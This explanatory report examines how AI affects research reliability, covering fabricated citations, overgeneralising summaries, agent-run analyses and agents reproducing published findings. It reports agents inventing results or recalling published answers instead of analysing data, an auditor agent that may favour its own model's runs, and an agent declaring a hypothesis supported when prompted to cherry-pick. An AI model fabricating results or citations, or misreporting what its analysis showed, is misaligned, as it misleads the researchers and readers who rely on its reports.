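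Some real references still had no match, so Zhao and colleagues don't label individual references as fake. They treat the unmatched share before LLMs, which was fairly stable until late 2022, as the method's normal error rate and count anything above it as hallucinated. In a hypothetical example, if 0.5% of titles had no match in 2021 and 0.9% had none in 2025, the estimated hallucination rate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

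By August 2025, the estimated rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants began to find and insert citations at that point, as well as polish prose.

The method assumes that the normal error rate would have stayed the same without LLMs. It may have risen anyway, for instance if recent papers cite more preprints that are too new to be in the databases. But papers whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing had more unmatched references, as did fields where such writing was more common. Changes in the databases alone wouldn't easily explain that.

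The total of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 is a projection that assumes the trends up to August continued until December. The monthly counts behind it are 3,353 for arXiv, 478 for bioRxiv, 767 for SSRN and 8,140 for PubMed Central. The last two may have been swapped, because at a rate of 1.91%, 767 hallucinated references would mean that SSRN papers listed only about 40,000 references that month, roughly a tenth of their average. If 767 is the count for the PubMed Central sample, the total is too low because it leaves out nine tenths of that archive. Either way, PubMed Central as a whole gained about 8,000 hallucinated references a month.

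### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published much less before 2023 than the last authors on similar papers without them. The gap was 62.1% on arXiv, 62.6% on bioRxiv, 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. By 2025 the two groups were publishing about the same amount. Small teams and single authors also had higher rates of hallucinated references. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and a small team has fewer people to spot it.

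The names in hallucinated references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known author. The researchers they did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those in comparable real references, and were slightly more likely to have male names. Well-known researchers appear more often in the training text, so models are more likely to generate their names. Part of the difference may come from the matching method, because a made-up "J. Wang" is more likely to be matched to someone with many publications.

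The real references in these papers also favoured prominent authors. This is compatible with the earlier finding that LLM users cite slightly newer and less-cited work, since a famous researcher's latest paper has had little time to collect citations.

### How many get past moderators and journals

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But 78.8% of all hallucinated references passed moderation, because moderators accept most submissions and don't systematically check reference lists.

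The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates were highest in the lowest-impact journals and lowest in the highest-impact ones, with no clear pattern in between.

Once a fake reference is in print, it becomes harder to detect. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these match no real publication. An author who searches for the title may find such an entry and conclude that the paper exists. The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' method, because they accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fake reference that other authors copied would count as real.

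### Why another audit found only 4,046

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University published an audit in *The Lancet* that found far fewer fabricated references. It covered 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open collection between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gains about twice as many fabricated references every month as the audit found in total.

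Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team checked. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of all references. The auditors compared each remaining reference's title with the title PubMed lists under its number. If the two differed, software searched four databases for the cited title, and the auditors counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

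An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could find a reference to one only if the LLM made up a number or a publisher's software attached one by mistake. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the most obvious fakes are probably among the references the audit left out. Those omitted references could account for the whole gap. If all the hallucinated references in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central estimate had no PubMed number, about 1.2% of the references without one would be fake. Checking a few thousand of them by hand could test this.

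The two teams also counted differently. The Lancet group wanted to be sure of each case and estimated that 91% of its flagged references were fabricated. According to Practical Neurology, the group didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the old level, which would include real papers whose titles an LLM had garbled. The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum, and the true number for PubMed Central is probably closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate, though that estimate is much less certain for any individual paper.

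Both teams found a steep rise, and this is the most reliable result because their methods have different weaknesses. Neither team can prove that an LLM wrote a particular reference. The Lancet group also found signs of paper mills, companies that sell fraudulent papers. For example, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in a single surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

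When the audit ended in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake citations, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Many of those papers were only months old, and publishers may not have known about the fake references. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the audit was "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones.

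### Many papers or a careless few?

On arXiv, 0.39% of references were hallucinated, and the average paper had about 30 references. If each reference had the same independent chance of being hallucinated, about 89% of papers (0.9961³⁰) would have none and about 11% would have at least one. The table shows the same calculation for the other archives and compares the results with the changes that Zhao and colleagues observed.

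| Archive | References per paper | Papers with a fake if errors were independent | Rise in papers with up to 10% unmatched references | Rise in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 30 | 11% | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 81 | 16% | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN | 64 | 71% | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 51 | 13% | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

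Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that a few papers full of fake references aren't the main source of the growth, because most of it is in papers where only a small share of the references is fake. Still, the fakes are more concentrated than they would be by chance. The share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. If the errors were independent, about 71% of papers on SSRN would have had at least one.

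The Lancet audit shows the clustering more clearly. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2.5 million papers. If these had been spread at random, we would expect fewer than one paper to have three or more. In fact 246 papers did, including one on bladder surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about LLMs from late 2025 and early 2026. He found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012 (0.14%), and 11 of them were in two papers. One had seven among 336 references and the other had four among 194, so about 2% of each list was fake. Both papers would fall into Zhao and colleagues' lowest band, which explains how the fakes can make up a small part of each paper and still come from a minority of authors. Finding one fake reference in a paper is therefore a good reason to check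 the rest.

Conference audits also show that hallucinated references are increasing rapidly. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed hallucinated references at the main computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

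### Detectors that flag real papers

Authors and editors can run software that looks up each reference in a paper. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, ranging from a wrong DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) to a source they couldn't find.

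| Tool | Problem references found, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. These false alarms matter much more in ordinary use, where fakes are rare. At a fabrication rate of 0.39%, 10,000 references contain 39 fakes. A tool with Hallucinator's error rates would find about 34 of them and also flag more than 3,900 real references, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Three documents are too few to estimate the error rates precisely, and the tools do worse when they have to read references from a PDF. But even a tool that wrongly flagged 4% of real references would produce about ten false alarms for every fake it found.

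İlter's study shows how such errors can produce a false finding. In the first version, from January 2026, he reported that 17.0% of the citations in his 50 survey papers could not be traced. A reader's question prompted him to check the figure, and he withdrew it in November. His software had read the references from PDFs, where spaces often disappear, so it joined DOIs to the text that followed and then failed to find them. It had also treated pieces of tables as references.

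Of the 939 citations he had called phantoms, none was fabricated. The software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. Zhao and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because they subtract the pre-LLM error rate and read the original source files for 60.9% of arXiv papers.

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications. One cited a real paper about a method called Self-Refine under its correct arXiv number, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Checking only the number would make this reference look genuine. An automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine, because the software often couldn't find the real paper when the title had been changed. İlter had to read the entries to identify the other seven.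 He made the final judgements with help from Claude, and no second person checked them.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

Most wrong citations probably refer to papers that exist. A 2015 review of medical journals estimated that 25.4% of citations misreported their source and that 11.9% of all citations did so seriously. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites this review and gives an example from research methods. In one study, a team counted how many focus groups other researchers had used. The team later examined 205 articles that cited the study and found that 50.7% treated its description as advice on how many to use.

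People made all of these errors, and LLMs should be judged against them. Hallucinated references make up well under 1% of citations in most archives, so even a small change in how often papers misreport real sources would matter more. Nobody has yet measured that change across the published literature. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations of real papers are the "bigger and more important problem".

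LLMs might also help to find such errors. Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,453 citations, each paired with the passage it refers to. About a third were correct. Each of the others contained one of nine kinds of error, such as a changed number, a reversed finding or a claim broader than the source supports. The team gave eight LLMs, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the citing sentence and the passage and asked them to classify each citation.

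With reasoning switched on, the models separated correct citations from incorrect ones 95% to 98% of the time. They were much worse at identifying the type of error. This was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most cases of an error and rarely reports it where it is absent. The models scored 0.28 to 0.53 for overgeneralisation and 0.19 to 0.43 for claims with only partial support. They also sometimes missed an error because they corrected an odd phrase or a wrong name in their reasoning before judging the citation.

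The 95% to 98% figures would be lower in real use. Almost half of the incorrect citations had no connection to the passage, which made them easy to notice. Researchers also created most of the errors by altering correct sentences, and real authors' mistakes are often subtler. Each model received the right passage, whereas someone checking a paper has to find it first. Even so, the test suggests that a current model could catch many obvious errors if an author gave it each source alongside the sentence that cites it.

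### Summaries that claim too much

An assistant's summary of a paper can get every fact right and still drop the conditions that limit the result. Suppose a study found that butterflies followed their food plants at 12 sites in one country over three years. "Butterflies followed their food plants at the sites studied" is a fair summary, but "Butterflies follow their food plants" is a claim about all butterflies, which the study didn't test.

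Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most models made broader claims than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In the preprint, they also report that newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

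They also compared LLM summaries with summaries by people and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for overgeneralisation. They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference, because odds are not probabilities. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35% of LLM summaries did. That is three and a half times as many, which is still a large difference.

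The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants. Liu and colleagues found that late-2026 models still have difficulty identifying overgeneralisation, but identifying it in someone else's sentence is a different task from avoiding it in a summary. Users can reduce the risk by asking for each study's sample, place and period next to its finding, which makes it easier to see when a summary has left out a limit on that finding.

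### Literature reviews

Errors in reviews matter more than errors in most papers because other researchers rely on reviews instead of reading every study. The Lancet audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. Reviews tend to cite more papers, which may explain part of the difference. Columbia Nursing reports that some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews, which try to find and combine every study on a question and which doctors use to choose treatments.

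An invented paper is unlikely to change the combined result of a careful systematic review, because reviewers have to open each study to extract its numbers. It could change the result if an assistant extracted the numbers and nobody opened the papers. More commonly, an assistant might miss a relevant study or copy the wrong number from a real one, and checking for fake titles would not reveal either error.

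There is some evidence that AI tools can be about as accurate as people at reporting the literature. In the audit of the Kosmos agent, independent scientists judged 82.1% of its claims about the literature accurate, while the 2015 review implies that about 75% of citations in medical journals were free of errors. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different fields and use different definitions of an error, and the Kosmos figure rests on only 28 claims. Still, people make errors too, so AI-assisted reviews should be compared with human reviews rather than with a perfect one. A better test would have people and AI assistants review the same question, and then have specialists count the missed studies and misreported results without knowing who produced each review.

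## How reliable are the analyses that AI agents run?

Scientists can also give an AI agent a dataset and a question and get back a finished analysis with tables, figures and a conclusion. In early 2026, most social scientists were not yet doing this. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in which 81% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had taken up coding agents that write and run the analysis.

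### From a data file to a result

An agent usually starts by opening the file and printing a few rows to see what the columns contain. It then writes, runs and corrects a script, and may try several versions of the analysis before writing a conclusion. Errors can enter at any step, and the agent is sure to notice only errors that stop the script. It may misread a column, write code that doesn't carry out the method it names, pick a model that doesn't suit the data, or state a weak result too firmly.

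In an invented example, an AI agent uses a survey of 1,000 people in rural areas and 1,000 in cities to find out whether city people earn more. Survey files often store "no answer" as an impossibly large number, such as 999,996. The agent writes one line of Python, `data.groupby("area")["income"].mean()`, which averages the income column for each area and counts every "no answer" as an income of almost a million.

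| Area | People who answered | Their average income | Refusals | Average the script prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 995 | 35,000 | 5 | 39,825 |
| City | 985 | 35,000 | 15 | 49,475 |

The script runs without an error message, and both averages look like ordinary incomes. City people appear to earn 9,650 more, though the two groups earn the same. If real incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000, the gap is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). Printing the highest income in the file would have exposed the mistake, and so would comparing medians, because 20 refusals barely affect them.

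Other silent errors include wrong unit conversions and flawed formulae, according to *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026). *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that six LLMs gave varying results on one analysis task, even with the same prompt and settings. One cause was that when scripts kept only the first of several tied records, the sorting method determined which one they kept. The LLMs wrote their code in one go, so agents that can inspect and revise their output may do better.

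The usual tools for checking code automatically catch logic errors, security holes and bad style, but not mistakes of scientific method (*scicode-lint*, 2026). The line of Python above would pass these checks because it calculates an average correctly.

### Does AI help make scientists' code better or worse?

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) reports that, with agents, the slow part of scientific programming appears to be shifting from writing code to verifying it. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected 527 accounts in summer 2025, nearly all from the United States, each describing one recent programming task done with AI. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned checking the code by running it, 22.5% by inspecting its output and 19.4% by reading it. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0%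 mentioned asking another person.

People's confidence in their own checking was correlated with how much they trusted the AI and themselves, but not reliably with the checks they described. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

These accounts are short and written from memory, so people probably checked more than they mentioned. In the same group, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. They may skip these tests for one-off jobs like reshaping a table, which made up much of what they gave the AI. Most used ChatGPT rather than an agent.

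Evidence on the code itself comes mostly from professional software developers. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) reviews several trials. Across three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In another randomised study, developers working on projects they knew well were about 19% slower with early-2025 tools. A 2026 follow-up suggested that newer tools may speed up such work, but the researchers couldn't measure the change reliably.

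In the trial closest to scientific work, 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. The median participant completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, but the median score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That is a modest loss of understanding alongside a large gain in output, although a scientist who can't explain part of a script is unlikely to notice when that part is wrong.

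Studies of code quality disagree. *Bridging the Gap* cites research finding that AI-generated code has significantly more defects than human code. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, had developers modify code by hand and found no reliable difference in ease between code written with and without AI. Code from habitual AI users scored slightly higher on a quality measure after somebody else had modified it. None of these studies measured how often the final number is wrong, which matters most in research. Nobody seems to have compared this error rate in scientists' code before and after they had AI help.

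### How agents reason on the way to an answer

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of agents' reasoning, covers more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight domains. Four domains mainly require following a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, predicting the properties of materials and operating an atomic force microscope. Three rely more on inference from evidence: the agent identifies a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution from chemical tests, or a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

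One study tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b. Each model ran in two scaffolds, meaning software that sends an LLM prompts, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The agents came close to full marks on some of the procedural tasks when the instructions were detailed. On the broadest versions of the spectra and ion tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

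Scores don't show how an agent reached its answer, so the researchers also studied traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. An LLM labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, a change of belief or a commitment to an answer. It then linked related steps, such as a test and its hypothesis, to make a diagram of the reasoning that the researchers could search for good and bad patterns. For example, an agent that suspects silver in a solution should add something that distinguishes silver from mercury and drop the idea if the result doesn't fit. In a bad trace, the agent gets a result that doesn't fit but names silver anyway.

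| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Never changed a belief | 71% |
| Ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| Drew a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| Left a claim untested | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labelled the traces. On a sample of 25 traces, it agreed with human labellers 95.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. That is reassuring, but some of the agreement arose because an expert had already adjusted the labelling instructions until the output matched their own reading.

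The percentages are easy to over-interpret because they give the share of traces in which a pattern occurs. An agent that used nineteen results and ignored one would presumably count as ignoring evidence. The rate of ignoring evidence was 82% in the procedural tasks, where agents scored best, and 60% in the detective tasks. Procedural work may produce many results that need no response, such as a message that a file has been saved. Some of the agents that never revised a belief may have been right from the start. The researchers also don't report how often human scientists show the same patterns. The untested claims are harder to excuse, because they appeared in 63% of traces from the detective tasks, where the agent's job is to test claims.

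Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the underlying model matters far more than the scaffold. They estimated each model's reasoning ability by quizzing it on every domain, then used the estimates to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, the task and its breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. However, the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the LLM wrote its tool calls, while the oldest and newest models were more than a year apart. A scaffold in which a second agent reviews the first might have a larger effect.

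One much stronger form of help was to put part of an earlier successful run into the agent's history before it started. In tasks such as predicting material properties, one or two good steps were enough to raise performance. In the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution.

Agents were also inconsistent. On the spectra and ion tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed on all four to six attempts was below 5%. An agent that is right 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of being right five times in a row (0.55⁵). A scientist who runs such an agent once can't know whether that attempt succeeded.

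No one appears to have rerun this study on models released in 2026, so its percentages describe models that are now one or two generations old. Gusev and Bernal Neira's rule that measured limitations quickly become outdated applies here.

### Does the reasoning matter if the answer is right?

A chemist can name the right compound for poor reasons. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents may also have reasoned poorly, but the two researchers found no major error in the output they checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs. Science has never required discoveries to come from tidy reasoning, and people also have good ideas for bad reasons.

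This objection is convincing when something outside the agent can check the answer. A formal proof is valid regardless of how the agent found it. The Claude agents that beat 28 researchers at fixing bad behaviour in small LLMs received a score after every attempt, which let them correct their mistakes.

Most data analysis has no such check. Nobody can look up the true effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, so the only reason to believe an estimate is that the analysis was sound. An agent that habitually ignores warning signs can still get full marks on a test with a known answer, so the score can't be used to detect the habit. On a real dataset, the same habit could produce the wrong income gap in the example above. Ríos-García and colleagues are right that scoring final answers isn't enough, even if their figures exaggerate how often the reasoning fails.

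### One dataset, many answers

Two careful analysts can reach different results from the same data. Someone studying incomes has to decide whether to adjust for age, adjust for education, drop extreme values, use logarithms and include part-time workers. These five yes-or-no choices give 32 possible analyses, and a researcher could defend most of them. Specification search means trying several and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. It makes a chance finding look real because readers see only the reported test.

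AI agents can test many relationships and report the strongest within minutes, without anyone intending it. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. It compared all the variables and reported the strongest relationship, that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). That p-value would be fairly persuasive if this had been the only test. But ten variables make 45 pairs, and if none were truly related and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance of finding at least one result that strong.

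Teams of human analysts disagree even when they aren't looking for a particular answer. When 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found a significant effect and nine did not. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares agents with those teams by scoring how strongly each report supports a yes answer. By that measure, 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agents' analyses supported an effect. The agents' scores clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the humans' scores were more evenly spread.

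The red-card data are famous, so an agent may already know the published answer. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data, and others invented results. For their main study they added two datasets that LLMs were less likely to have seen. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025 and had another agent audit the full record of each one. The auditor rejected a third of them, for faults such as invented output or estimating the wrong quantity. The analyses that passed still disagreed, even about whether watching TV news goes with a stronger or weaker link between people's ideology and their policy views.

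Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and it rejected a smaller share of its own model's runs (18%) than of any other model's. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but the study doesn't rule out favouritism.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison with people and uses newer models. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT 5.5, each analysed the data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. The agents' estimates fell within the human range and varied no more than the human ones.

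A single run explored more methods than a single human team, but repeated runs of one agent varied less than human teams did. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the sampled human teams. A scientist therefore learns less from running an agent 20 times than from asking 20 colleagues, but more than from asking one.

Easy reanalysis can also make research more honest, because an agent can run all the defensible versions of an analysis and report the full range of results, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher describes asking Claude Code, with very little guidance, to do this for a published study. It varied the interactions and random effects in the statistical model, and proposed varying the prior assumptions. Those are sensible choices, but they all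 concern the model. A multiverse analysis that never varies how the data were cleaned would miss an error like the one in the income example.

### Asking for a particular answer

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to their conclusions. Other instructions encouraged agents to search for supporting analyses, and the strongest version did so quite openly. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

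Alizadeh and colleagues found that prompting agents to favor a hypothesis can leave their numerical results almost unchanged. They reran their agents with two altered prompts. One told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The other told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
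|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The table gives the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported. Claude Code's verdicts flipped, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The researchers traced the change in verdicts to how the agent decided what counted as support. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans set a rule in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the selective prompt only eight did, and at least ten of the other 12 declared support. Someone who read only the agent's summary would think the hypothesis was confirmed, even though the estimates had changed little.

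A scientist who writes the selective prompt is openly asking for cherry-picking and knows it. The stated-belief prompt is closer to what an honest user with strong opinions would write, and its effects were small enough to be due to chance.

Pressure can also make an LLM too sceptical. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) wrote summaries of four studies whose correct interpretation they knew, and had an LLM explain each one 30 times under each of four instructions. Another LLM judged the 480 answers. When the summary showed a real effect, 97% of the answers cast unjustified doubt on it if the instruction was to be brutally critical, and none did if the instruction was neutral. The critical instruction also told the model to look only for weaknesses, so the 97% partly measures how closely the model followed instructions.

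When the LLM had to look hard for signs of significance in a study too small to settle its question, it reached the wrong conclusion every time. Less expectedly, it usually refused to invent a finding and instead claimed that the study had shown there was no effect. Balani and Panda also describe an earlier experiment in which coding agents refused direct requests for a significant result, but searched for one when the request was about reporting uncertainty. Refusals therefore offer some protection, though a user can get around them without meaning to.

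### When an LLM makes the data

Social scientists also use LLMs to create data by labelling thousands of texts for features such as political ideology or hate speech. A few wrong labels can change a study's conclusion if they are more common in one group than another. In an invented example, 20% of the posts from each of two parties contain an economic argument. An LLM finds 90% of these posts in both parties, but also wrongly flags 5% of party A's other posts and 10% of party B's. It therefore labels 22% of party A's posts and 26% of party B's as containing an economic argument. With 1,000 posts from each party, that difference is statistically significant, even though the true rates are identical and the LLM labelled at least 90% of each party's posts correctly. Labelling more posts would make the false difference look more certain.

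Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling data with LLMs leads to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 LLMs and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models and 50% with the smallest. In most of these errors, the LLM's labels missed a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for ideology with some models.

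Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a statistically significant result. In 68.3% of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Yet the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in accidental errors. Both findings can hold if no prompt is consistently better than the others. In that case, refining the prompt would do little to reduce accidental errors, but a dishonest researcher could still reword it until the desired result came up by chance.

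These error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but some conclusions would also have changed if different people had done the labelling. Error rates approached 70% for results near the usual significance threshold, where small changes in any labels can change whether a result is significant. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models made fewer errors, so current ones probably do better, but even the most accurate models reached wrong conclusions.

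Human labels protected best against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no LLM, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers pooled human and LLM labels without correction. Statistical corrections can remove most of the false positives, but they can also raise the share of real effects that researchers miss by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that test or give advice on LLM labelling. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 ignored validation. Researchers who use an LLM for labelling should at least label a few hundred texts by hand and check whether the LLM makes the same kinds of error in each group they plan to compare.

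## Can AI agents tell whether published results reproduce?

An agent that can run a new analysis can also rerun a published one and check whether the output matches the numbers in the paper. Few people did such checks before AI, mainly because each one took a skilled person a long time.

### What a rerun involves

Suppose an editor wants to check the main table of a paper on butterfly migration. She downloads the authors' data and code and reads the instructions to find out which script makes which table. She then rebuilds the software environment by installing the right programming language and compatible versions of every add-on package the scripts use. She runs the scripts in order and compares each number in the output with the printed table.

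The software environment causes much of the trouble. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) list the problems they met in a set of published packages. Some scripts looked for files in a folder on the author's own computer, one used a function that newer versions of a Python library no longer have, and others ran only inside a particular editing program. These problems stop the code from running but aren't evidence that the findings are wrong.

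Someone has to fix these faults before the check can start. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) reports that successful checks of research software often depend more on reviewers' improvised debugging than on the authors' instructions. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) notes that recent projects needed hundreds of trained researchers to assess a negligible share of the social science literature.

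### Claude Code and Codex on 54 papers

Alizadeh's team, some of whom also ran the immigration experiment described earlier, wanted to test the agents rather than the papers, so they kept only results that they could reproduce themselves. They chose 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, ran each paper's code by hand three times, and dropped any result that didn't match the published one every time. They excluded one result because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. They turned the remaining results into 211 questions, such as how large a coefficient is in a particular table.

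Ten more questions call for a number that nobody can compute because the package lacks the data. For example, one study of cheating on surveys used a German and an American sample, but the authors deposited only the German one. The right answer to a question about the American sample is "No Data".

The researchers removed names and result files from the packages and blocked web access. Each agent attempted all 221 questions three times. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of them correctly and got every question right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly and got every question right for 35.8% of the papers. Both models date from early 2026, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

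Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, usually because it couldn't get the code to run. Claude Code repaired the environment every time. A quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong. Codex scored only 47.2% with the instructions given to Claude Code, so it received longer ones. These included translating programs written for Stata, a commercial statistics package, into the free language R, and Codex did badly on those programs.

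These rates don't measure how reproducible social science is, because the researchers had already excluded the results that didn't reproduce. A perfect agent would score 100% however many published results fail to reproduce. The audit by Miske and colleagues, described earlier, is a better guide to reproducibility in the field.

The test also leaves out the case that would worry an editor most, where the code runs properly but gives a different number from the published one. All ten irreproducible questions involve missing data instead. An agent that reports the code's output faithfully would expose a wrong published number, but this benchmark doesn't measure how often agents would do so.

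For checking whole papers, the 78.0% matters more than the 93.4%. All 54 papers contributed results that reproduce, yet Claude Code got at least one answer wrong for 22% of them. If a journal checked 100 papers, 20 of which really fail to reproduce, and the agent caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 22% of the other 80, about 18 of its 38 flags would be false alarms, or nearly half. Someone would have to look into each flag before writing to the authors.

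### Could the agents have remembered the answers?

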